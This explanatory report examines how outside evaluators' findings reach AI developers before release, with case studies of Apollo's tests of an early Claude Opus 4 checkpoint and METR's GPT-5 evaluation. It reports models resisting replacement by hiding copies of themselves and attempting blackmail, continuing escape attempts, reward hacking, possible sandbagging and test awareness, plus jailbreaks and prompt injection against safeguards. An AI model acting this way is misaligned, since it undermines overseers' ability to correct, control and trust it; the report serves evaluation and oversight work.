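# When outside evaluators' findings reach AI companies, and whether they can still change a release

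## How a model moves from training to release, and where outside testing fits

External evaluators of frontier AI are private or governmental organisations outside an AI company that test its most capable models or check its safety claims about them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other developers give such evaluators access to some models before the public gets them. The evaluators typically look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and for ways around the developer's safeguards. They report their findings to the developer, which decides whether to offer the model outside the company, to whom, and with which safeguards (the release decision).

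Outside evaluators usually get access through private contracts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can substantially influence when these assessments happen, what they cover and what is published about them. They also cite cases where government testers found safety issues that developers then fixed before release. Outside findings can therefore change a model before it is released, but whether they do depends a good deal on timing.

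### From pretraining to general release

Development starts with pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network, often for months, to predict what comes next in a vast body of text and other data. The resulting model has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer shapes its behaviour, partly with example answers and partly with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage.

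During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are frozen versions of the model. Testing an early checkpoint gives an evaluator more time, but the checkpoint can differ a lot from the model that the company releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, provides for testing a checkpoint during development if forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk by then.

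Staff usually start using a model before anyone outside the company does. This internal deployment carries its own risks, since the model may write code or run experiments on the company's systems. Most outside evaluators never see internal deployment, except for embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for weeks or months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public.

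The developer sometimes then offers a limited preview to a small group of chosen users before general release. At general release, it also publishes a system card describing the model's tests and safeguards. These stages overlap. Post-training can continue while staff use a checkpoint, and a developer can retrain a filter or ban an account long after launch.

### Who decides, and what outside findings count for

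At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends a course of action. Under OpenAI's framework, leadership can reject that recommendation or decide without the group, and the board can reverse the decision. Outside findings serve as advice to the group. OpenAI commits to having third parties test capabilities only if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

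OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, uses no firmer wording. It says OpenAI "may" seek input from independent evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes such input as additional evidence that helps inform the company's decisions. Neither framework commits OpenAI to hold a release until an outside result arrives.

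At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision. They approve a risk report, the company's written argument about how much risk its models pose, along with any development or release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose the same risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

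Formal outside review covers Anthropic's risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each model. When it commissions a review, it sends the report to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have normally approved the report. Anthropic says it usually also seeks feedback on drafts from trusted outsiders, and wants to move towards finishing the full review before the board and the trust consider the report. For now, a full review is compulsory only if the trust requests one, or if the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk.

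It is harder to tell from outside who at Google DeepMind approves a release of Gemini, Google's model family. How much weight that person gives to outside findings is also an open question. This lack of clarity is common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development, and did not specify clearly who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

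### The evaluators, and where their days go

Five organisations come up repeatedly. METR, a research nonprofit in California, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive people or hide their abilities. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures models' dangerous capabilities and tries to break their safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, is AISI's American counterpart.

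Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, reviewed their public statements in 2024 and found that they hardly used external evaluators before releasing models. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. Google DeepMind had shared a model with AISI, though Stein-Perlman thought the sharing was minimal. He later added a case he had missed, in which outside groups had several weeks with a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro and could switch off its safety filters. One reader of the survey said they had asked an employee at one of these labs about outside testing, and the employee replied that outsiders are very slow and that the company is far better at eliciting what its models can do.

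That remark is secondhand and comes from an unnamed person, but it is still the best argument for keeping evaluators out of a tight schedule. To judge it, readers need to know what evaluators do during an access window, the days when they can test the model.

The evaluator first has to get the model running inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it recover from mistakes. How long this takes depends partly on the developer. Another reader of Stein-Perlman's survey, who seemed to have first-hand knowledge of METR's early work with Anthropic, recalled that the company kept rebuilding its systems, which made it hard just to keep the model available.

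The next step is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get a model to show its full ability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when AISI raised the budget in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A rushed test can therefore miss an ability that an attacker with more time would find.

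Running the tests takes time and computing power, especially when the evaluator repeats the developer's own tests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that repeating all of them takes substantial resources. This is one reason assessors more often repeat only the tests whose results look surprising or fall close to a danger threshold.

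Someone then has to check the results, and this is the step most easily rushed when time is short. METR's first pass on GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes were reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring. With GPT-5.5, Apollo tested whether the model would underperform on purpose if high scores might block its release, and it still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness, a recognition that it was being tested, in 52% of those samples, which makes the score less reassuring.

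Finally, developers want to check the evaluator's report for confidential details and mistakes before it is published. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. This review delays publication, but evaluators can still tell the developer about a serious problem on the day they find it.

So the employee had a point about slowness, but the same work also takes time when a developer's own staff do it. Anthropic (2026) admits in the published history of its scaling policy that a round of its own evaluations finished three days past a three-month deadline because the teams were still refining their elicitation. In 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, which is evidence against the idea that insiders always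 do this better. Where insiders do have an advantage, part of it is knowledge they can share. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on elicitation, and METR and Apollo have had access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5.

### What a finding can still change

If a finding is sound and the developer wants to act on it, the time needed for a fix depends mostly on how deep in the system the change has to go. Few figures on this are public, and the best ones come from a problem that OpenAI found itself.

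In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for release. The pause followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of development over safety concerns. Retraining a model to remove a fault and testing it again would take time beyond the two weeks OpenAI spent making it safe to continue training.

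Astra also gives a rough figure for how long it takes to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI determined on 7 August that the model might be Critical, and confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its *Safety overview* (2026) records that it released the model with much stronger protections two days later, 27 days after the first determination. The figure is rough because OpenAI was also tightening its defences for other reasons. The company began the work on a suspicion, weeks before it was sure, as its framework prescribes. An evaluator's preliminary warning could also prompt a company to start early.

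Companies can change smaller protections faster. In 2024, Anthropic planned to respond to a new jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, by patching the vulnerability, adjusting the model's prompting if no patch was ready, and retraining and testing its classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers. It did not say how long these steps would take. The smallest change is to the wording of the documents, which a company can revise even after launch. OpenAI (2026) amended Astra's system card on 22 and 29 September, about three and four weeks after release.

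| What can change | Rough repair time, including a test of the fix | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Weeks to months | Estimate; the pause at OpenAI alone took two weeks |
| Major new safeguards | About four weeks | 27 days for Astra at OpenAI |
| An existing misuse filter | Days to two weeks | Estimate |
| Who gets access | Hours to days | Estimate; longer if the company has to vet users |
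| Launch date | None | A decision; the cost is the delay itself |
| Document wording | Hours to days | Estimate |

### Lead time and repair time

Lead time, *L*, is the number of days between the findings reaching the developer and the model's release. Repair time, *R*, is the number of days that the developer needs to fix the problem and test the fix. A fix fits the schedule only if

*L* ≥ *R*.

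If *L* is smaller, the company has four options. It can delay the launch by at least *R* − *L* days, restrict access to users with whom the flaw matters less, add a different safeguard that it can finish within *L* days, or release the model and disclose the problem. (Meeting the condition guarantees nothing, of course. A company with plenty of time may still decide that a fix is not worth the trouble.)

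If an evaluator gets access *A* days before launch and needs *T* days to reach a finding, the company has *L* = *A* − *T* days left for repairs. Each extra day of careful checking reduces *L* by one.

In an invented case, a developer gives an evaluator access 21 days before launch. Setup takes 3 days, elicitation 5, testing 3 and checking 3, so the finding arrives after 14 days (*T*), with 7 left before launch (*L*). The evaluator has found a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals on dangerous biology. Retraining the refusals and testing the result would take 20 days, delaying the launch by 13. Retraining the misuse filter would take 6 days, leaving one to spare. If the new filter fails its test and needs another 6 days, the company must either delay the launch by 5 days or release the model with a known vulnerability.

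Skipping the 3 days of checking would raise *L* to 10, still far too little for retraining, and the developer would be acting on a result that might be wrong. Earlier access helps more, but even 28 days of access, roughly what the 20-business-day standard for outside access would give, leaves only 14 days for repairs. Retraining fits only if access starts at least 34 days before launch, and an evaluator starting that early may well be testing an early checkpoint.

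If a developer gives outside evaluators a version of the model 40 days before release, and they report a problem with 26 days left, 20 days of retraining would leave 6. Someone should then test the model again, because retraining has changed it. Six days are just enough to repeat the test runs and check the results, provided the old harness and prompts still work on the new version and the second round finds no problems.

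## Claude Opus 4, where an evaluator advised against releasing an early version

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, on 22 May 2025. Before the launch, it had hired Apollo Research to test an early checkpoint for sabotage and deception, and Apollo advised against deploying that version. Anthropic kept training, checked the result with its own tests, and released a later version that Apollo had not tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reproduces Apollo's summary, including the advice, so outsiders can follow the case closely. Fortune (2025) reported the advice a day after the launch and noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing model cards.

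### Apollo's tests and its advice

Apollo was looking for in-context scheming, in which a model works out from the material in front of it that deception would help, then covertly pursues a goal its developers would not want. Each test places the model in a small fictional workplace, usually with a goal set by the system prompt (a developer's or business's standing instructions, placed above the conversation). The model then learns of an obstacle from the files it reads, such as a plan to replace it, and Apollo counts how often it responds by scheming.

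How strongly the prompt emphasizes a goal makes a big difference. In the setting it calls a strong goal nudge, Apollo might tell the model to advance renewable energy and add that nothing else matters. Without the nudge, Apollo only states the goal. In one question-answering test, Apollo can leave out the goal and see whether the model still gives wrong answers on purpose to stop its developers from removing an ability.

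The early checkpoint engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It was also more proactive, and sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo questioned it afterwards. In the most extreme transcript, a fictional farming company was about to replace the model, which had adopted an animal-welfare strategy. The model forged a "legally binding" commitment to that strategy, drafted a fake press release, hid copies of itself and wrote a script to restore its settings after it was replaced. The plan would probably have failed even in the toy setting, because one of the scheduled jobs was misconfigured.

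The checkpoint was worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier Claude models were, and Apollo did not think it was capable enough to cause a catastrophe when it schemed. But it schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

Four weeks after the launch, Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) explained the advice and partly qualified it. One reason for the advice was the high rate of scheming under strong prompting. Apollo also worried that the checkpoint schemed at least sometimes in almost every test even without such prompting, and that its behaviour looked more agentic and harmful than anything Apollo had seen before. But Apollo did not know how Anthropic had trained the model, or which safeguards it had applied or planned to add. A newer set of tests, better suited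 to predicting behaviour in real use, was not ready in time. Apollo called its advice a "soft recommendation" and remained unsure whether it had been too cautious.

It also offered a better wording, which advised Anthropic to investigate where the scheming came from, especially without the nudge, and to do further safety training before deploying the model inside or outside the company. This version is much more useful to a developer with a few weeks left, because it describes work to do. The original sentence reads like a final judgment of a model that Anthropic was still changing.

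Neither Anthropic nor Apollo says when the assessment took place, but the date can be guessed from the transcripts. The forged press release is dated 29 April 2025. Apollo had started generating believable dates for its scenarios because models had noticed implausible ones, and a transcript from the released model has dates in late May, just after the launch. If the fictional dates track the real ones, Apollo was still testing the early checkpoint about 23 days before release, so the lead time was probably three weeks or less.

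### The repair and the release

Anthropic called the increase in scheming over Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous frontier model, highly concerning. It attributed the results largely, though not entirely, to the checkpoint obeying harmful system prompts far too readily. Its own testers had seen the same fault. When a system prompt cast an early checkpoint as a shopping assistant for the dark web, it searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Early checkpoints also complied almost every time when testers asked them to run a medical advice app that sold sham products.

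While investigating, Anthropic's staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it, but they did not think the omission was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several rounds of changes to the alignment training. The final model complied with the sham-medicine prompts about as rarely as earlier Claude models had. When it still followed harmful system prompts, the tester had usually also written the beginning of the model's answers.

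The *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025), finalised five months after the release, also discusses these changes. An appendix describes the influence of early alignment evaluations on training as mostly "high level". Anthropic used the results in deciding how much harmlessness training to do and how much weight that training should give to system prompts. It also made a few dozen RL prompts with the tool it used for its automated audits. These prompts had no appreciable effect, even on the narrow behaviours they targeted, so they do not explain the improvement.

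Anthropic relied heavily on that audit tool to check later versions. An AI agent played a user or tester and tried to draw out bad behaviour, inventing new approaches as it went. It worked from 207 written instructions, some of which set up chances to escape oversight, similar in spirit to Apollo's tests. A second model then scored the 414 conversations with the final version on ten scales, including deception and self-preservation. Largely from this evidence, Anthropic concluded that the released model would behave roughly like other deployed models in Apollo's kind of scenario. It acknowledged that it had no results for the released model on Apollo's own tests.

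Anthropic reported that the final version still had serious faults. If the model believed it had already begun escaping from Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue, because the company had added training against this only very late. In a test set in a fictional office, the model learned that it was going to be replaced and that an engineer was having an affair. It tried blackmail in 84% of runs even when its replacement shared its values, though Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the only alternative was to accept replacement. One employee later wrote that the team had made no targeted attempt to remove the blackmail because they did not understand why it happened, and training on near-copies of the test would have been too narrow a fix.

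Anthropic could release a model with these faults because its decision did not depend on the model being well aligned. Its scaling policy required tests of dangerous capabilities in weapons, hacking and autonomy. Government institutes in the US and UK also tested the model before release, but covered the same areas. Because Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon, it released the model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft.

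Anthropic argued that Opus 4 posed no major new risk from scheming because it had found no coherent hidden goals and the model was bad at doing harm unnoticed. In one test, the model had to complete a secret harmful task while a monitor read its reasoning. Opus 4 never succeeded, while Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 12% of the time. This fits Apollo's view that the early checkpoint lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. Apollo based its advice on how often the model schemed, a measure that had little formal weight in the release decision.

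### What Apollo's finding caused

Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what Anthropic's own staff had already seen in the same checkpoint. The examples of the model obeying harmful prompts were severe enough that the company would very likely have fixed the problem without Apollo.

It is harder to tell how much credit Apollo deserves for the repair of the missing dataset, because Anthropic gives no date for discovering the omission. Apollo deserves a fair share if its report prompted or sped up the search, but almost none if someone had already found the gap. The appendix on training does not help much, since it groups Apollo's alignment evaluations with the company's own. It is also unclear whether Apollo's tests inspired any of the similar scenarios in the automated audits, which Anthropic kept adding to throughout training.

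Apollo reported that the early checkpoint deceived more than any of the other companies' models it had run through the same tests. Anthropic was poorly placed to make that comparison, because a developer that sees only its own checkpoints can tell only whether one is worse than the last. The comparison may well have led Anthropic to give higher priority to a repair already under way, though no one there has said so.

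Apollo's evaluation certainly affected the published documents, because Anthropic printed Apollo's summary and advice. Anthropic did not release the early checkpoint, but it had presumably never meant to release an unfinished version, so it is hard to say whether it was following Apollo's advice. The advice against internal deployment could have mattered more in practice, but Anthropic did not make clear in its response to Apollo whether staff were using that checkpoint or whether anyone restricted it.

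### The missing retest

Many readers objected that Apollo should have tested the repaired model. A commenter on Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) found it "a strange choice" to receive such advice and then not hire Apollo again for the final version. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that if a company keeps testing and retraining a model until the results look acceptable, the released version is bound to pass those tests, but it may have passed by luck or only on cases close to those the company tried. On this argument, Anthropic's belief that Apollo would have found less scheming in the final model is weak evidence, because the company had kept going until it held that belief. Nostalgebraist wanted some tests that never guide training and run only on the final version, and more outside tests of that version, including one like Apollo's.

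In reply, an Anthropic employee who coauthored the system card said the real stopping rule was to continue until the team was reasonably confident there were "no remaining issues severe enough to be worth delaying the launch over". The team gave more weight to tests that had not informed training, though it had held none back until the end. The coauthor also thought that a model hiding its aims would probably have revealed them in at least one of the many early checkpoints. Another employee pointed out that most of the testing was an adaptive search for bad behaviour, which is harder to pass by memorising cases. But the employee conceded that the same problem returns if a company trains until its best search finds nothing.

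Anthropic's tests covered the same broad behaviour as Apollo's in a much wider range of situations, but they were less separate from the model's training. Although Apollo had published the general design of its scenarios in December 2024, it never gave Anthropic the full details of this assessment, so Anthropic could not easily have trained the model to pass it. A rerun by Apollo would have been about as close to a held-out test as anyone could arrange at short notice.

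After the launch, Apollo Research compared the released model with the early checkpoint. Without the strong nudge, the released model schemed about half as often, a statistically significant drop, but still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. With the nudge, the overall rate did not change significantly. The released model improved on four of the seven tasks and got worse on three.

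This pattern doesn't fit well with Anthropic's explanation. If the early checkpoint schemed mainly because it obeyed system prompts too readily, the repair should have helped most under the strongest prompts, but Apollo found no clear improvement there. The explanation could still be right, because a model might learn to refuse a request to buy fentanyl and still obey an instruction to pursue renewable energy above all else, which isn't harmful in the same way. Even so, the retest provides no evidence that the repair fixed the behavior Apollo had seen under strong prompting.

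Anthropic's prediction that the released model would be roughly in line with others was therefore too optimistic compared with its own Sonnet models, but it may have been fair compared with the newest models from other companies. Apollo found that more capable models scheme more on average, and it had made its original comparison before testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are easy to overinterpret. Apollo acknowledges that its tests do not separate a model's ability to scheme from its inclination to do so, and that it is hard to draw practical recommendations from them. Models were also beginning to notice flaws in the scenarios, such as implausibly small files, although fewer than 1% of runs contained written reasoning in which the model recognised a test and acted on it.

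If the same results had arrived a week before launch, they probably would not have stopped the release, given Anthropic's reasons for it. But Anthropic could have printed a measurement instead of a belief, and would have had a reason to look again at strongly worded goals. It was already warning users to be careful with prompts such as "take initiative", and could have extended the warning to prompts that tell a model nothing else matters. Anthropic revised the system card in July and September 2025. The changelog lists a new footnote, formatting fixes and corrected numbers for a coding test, but nothing about Apollo's comparison.

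### Early warning or an accurate picture

For a repair and a retest both to fit before launch, the lead time has to cover both:

*L* ≥ *R* + *T*′,

where *T*′ is the number of days that the evaluator needs to repeat its tests on the repaired version. If Apollo had needed a week, Anthropic would have had to deliver a nearly final model by about 15 May, or launch a little later. The late-May dates in the transcript of the released model suggest that Apollo was in fact running its tests within about a week of the launch.

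An early test gives the developer time to change the training, and Anthropic did change it. But the evaluator also spends part of its access window on faults the developer may already know about, and a glaring fault can make subtler ones harder to detect. In Apollo's tests, for example, a strong general tendency to obey system prompts could look much like a deeper tendency to deceive. Telling the evaluator which faults are known and what training is still to come would reduce the wasted time, but Apollo had hardly any of this information.

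If the evaluator tests only the release candidate, its findings apply to the model users will get, but they arrive when retraining would delay the release. The obvious compromise is to test an early checkpoint thoroughly and rerun the most worrying tests on the candidate. If the evaluator keeps some of those tests private, the developer is also less likely to have trained the model to pass them. The rerun still has to come early enough for the company to act on a bad result.

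Some of Apollo's later work comes close to this. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its assessments up to July 2026. OpenAI gave Apollo a representative final checkpoint of GPT-5.5, which Apollo compared with earlier checkpoints and older models. Apollo made a similar comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its work with Anthropic, however, it tested a single snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

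## GPT-5, where results came six days before launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's list of published access dates, reports that METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July and sent OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. An AI model did much of the compiling and a person spot-checked it, but the dates fit the three weeks that OpenAI gives for the evaluation, and Lucas Sato of METR has confirmed the interim report of 1 August. METR therefore got access 28 days before launch (*A*) and took 22 days to reach a finding (*T*), which left OpenAI a lead time of 6 days (*L*). Only three of those were full working days, because 1 August was a Friday and the launch was on a Thursday.

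Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 was about the model's behavior, while METR mainly wanted to know whether GPT-5 was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. METR concluded that this was unlikely, so we don't know how OpenAI would have handled a bad result six days before launch.

### What METR tested

METR tested gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists METR's four tentative conclusions. METR thought the model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, and unlikely to be able to sabotage AI development or strategically mislead researchers about its abilities. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be capable of rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run without human help and keeps anyone from shutting it down. Finally, METR thought these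 judgments held with some margin, so they would probably still apply to a somewhat better model.

The main evidence was the model's time horizon. METR measures how long people take to complete a set of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)ᵇ).

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

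For gpt-5-thinking, *H* was about 2 hours 15 minutes, up from 1 hour 30 minutes for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours, but METR judged that abilities at this level were far from sufficient to pose the dangers it was considering. But METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called the model "somewhat above-trend" in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* and said that the world was not on track to handle its successors safely.

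A low score means little if the model is underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). METR ran an AI monitor over 789 test runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But people who read the model's reasoning found that it sometimes identified that it was in a test and changed its approach accordingly. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on.

METR acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined these tests. It thought GPT-5 could have done so undetected only if there had been an unlikely leap in the model's abilities. METR could not rule out such a leap from its own results, so it needed to know how OpenAI had trained the model.

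### How METR came to ask for more than access

METR had learned from earlier OpenAI models how little it could conclude in a week. It had access to o1-preview for six days, from 3 to 9 September 2024, and OpenAI released the model on 12 September. METR found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities", and a release decision depends on that upper bound. The scores rose a lot after small changes to the agent software, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR's results were roughly a lower bound on what the models could do.

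METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025 and had access for seven days, which left practically no time between its tests and the launch. METR thought large risks were unlikely, mostly because of its general understanding of what models can and cannot do, and the tests were consistent with that view. OpenAI also shared information from its own testing, and METR wrote that checking a developer's internal results was a promising form of oversight. This suits a short access window because the developer has already done the time-consuming testing.

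OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. According to the system card, METR's work took 15 days, while METR gives three weeks. These may both be right, since 15 working days are three weeks. Even three weeks was a short time for testing. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it had used only simple agent software and expected better performance "with more elicitation effort". METR added that testing capabilities before deployment was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

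Days before that release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds two complaints from the same report. A former technical employee thought it was bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the released model. OpenAI had also run its most demanding misuse tests, which involve fine-tuning on specialised data, only on older and weaker models.

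OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR's dates support much of the Financial Times account. METR had about a week each with o1-preview and GPT-4.5, though it had longer with o3 than the newspaper's sources describe. I expect automation to help mostly with running tests, but with o1-preview, METR struggled to adapt its software and work out why the model failed.

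 For GPT-5 it got four weeks, sight of some of the model's reasoning, and written answers about how OpenAI had trained it.

### OpenAI's assurances and its right to review

The written answers came from what METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls an assurance checklist, which was new at the time. OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It said the abilities METR measured matched what it would expect from the increase in computing power. It also said it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and of no elicitation technique that would drastically improve those results.

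Each answer covers something that more testing could not easily establish. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, the clean result from 789 runs would have been nearly worthless. METR said the information made it much more confident than it had been in earlier evaluations. But this confidence depends on OpenAI's honesty and on how well it knows its own model. When METR used the checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, it said it had not independently verified the answers and was assuming they were true.

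METR evaluated Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

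The GPT-5 report went through a similar review. According to Sato, METR removed details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report of 1 August, none of which affected its conclusions. The last omission is unfortunate because that context might have shown what OpenAI did with the results in the six days before launch.

METR takes no payment for this work, which removes one source of pressure. It may also freely publish anything that depends only on access the public now has, so if OpenAI had blocked a worrying time horizon, METR could have measured it again after launch and published the result. OpenAI could more easily block conclusions based on the model's private reasoning or on the checklist. METR's findings on GPT-5 and Codex-Max were favourable, so OpenAI had little reason to use its veto, and the fact that it didn't is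 weak evidence of how it would treat a damaging report.

### What six days could have changed

METR noted in OpenAI's system card that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed when it received access. The dangers it was studying can arise while staff use a model internally, or if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). On this view, even the full 28 days would have been too few, and developers should assess these risks before or during training.

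OpenAI's remaining options would have depended on which conclusion had been different. If GPT-5 had been able to make AI research ten times faster, OpenAI's own researchers would have benefited first. They could have kept using the model even if the launch was postponed, but OpenAI could have restricted internal use within days. If the model had been capable of rogue replication, postponing the launch would have helped more, because the model would have had fewer chances to act outside the company. Better protection against theft would probably have taken weeks. If it had taken as long as the new safeguards for Astra, work started on 1 August would have ended on 28 August, three weeks after the launch date.

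Evidence that GPT-5 could sandbag successfully would have been the hardest to deal with, because it would have cast doubt on all the other tests, including OpenAI's own tests of hacking and biology. OpenAI could not have redone those in six days.

If METR's preliminary result had been alarming, OpenAI would also have had to decide whether to believe it. The result would have contradicted OpenAI's own tests of whether the model could improve AI systems, which showed modest gains, below its "High" threshold. The two teams could easily have spent the three working days before launch finding out why, and the sensible response would have been to postpone the launch while they did. OpenAI does not say in the system card whether it would have done so. In September 2026 it took the bigger step of abandoning a release, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety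 concerns* (2026), though it is unclear whether outside evaluators had any part in that.

OpenAI did act on other outside findings about GPT-5 before launch. Two groups spent two weeks testing for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email for the model to follow. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable, and OpenAI changed its safeguards and the links between ChatGPT and other services before the release. But when OpenAI published the system card on launch day, it was still patching a jailbreak AISI had found that got past every layer of protection against biological misuse. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 80 hours over one week attacking the system and found several partial weaknesses, some of which OpenAI planned to fix after deployment.

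OpenAI defended launching with such weaknesses by arguing that an attacker would need weeks or months of persistent attempts to cause severe harm, and that OpenAI's monitoring would probably lead to a ban in that time. This argument is reasonable for misuse through OpenAI's own service, where the company can watch accounts and keep improving its filters. The argument would not have worked for the risks METR was studying, since OpenAI cannot patch a stolen copy of the model.

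A company can also handle a late bad result more easily if it has prepared for one. OpenAI had no definite evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its stronger biological safeguards as a precaution and reused filters it had built for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. SecureBio was testing a version of GPT-5 labelled 26 July, less than two weeks before launch. If SecureBio had found the model more dangerous than OpenAI thought, many of the necessary protections would already have been in place.

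### A judgment that covers the next model

METR's fourth conclusion was also useful after the launch. METR expected the risks to stay low for further improvements no larger than the step from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, and later specified that this assumed no important changes to the model's architecture or to what the model can access.

In time-horizon terms, that step was a factor of 1.5, from 1 hour 30 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes. Another step of the same size would lead to a model with a horizon of about 3 hours 20 minutes. If horizons double every *D* months, the step takes

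*D* × log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 *D* months.

METR had estimated a doubling time of seven months over the long run and four months more recently. By a rough calculation from those estimates, its August judgment covered new models for 2.3 to 4.1 months, until some time between mid-October and early December 2025. OpenAI may already have been training or using some of those models when GPT-5 came out, so the findings came early for them, though late for GPT-5.

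GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out on 19 November with a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, inside the margin. METR called it a low-risk incremental improvement. METR also saw a flaw in defining the margin as a certain gain in ability, because nobody can know whether a new model falls within it without testing that model. It therefore switched to a forecast for the next six months, assuming OpenAI made no exceptional breakthrough or increase in computing power.

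To make the forecast, METR repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points. It assumed OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days earlier, which adds two months of growth to the forecast. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the results, a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and used 20 hours as a more cautious upper bound.

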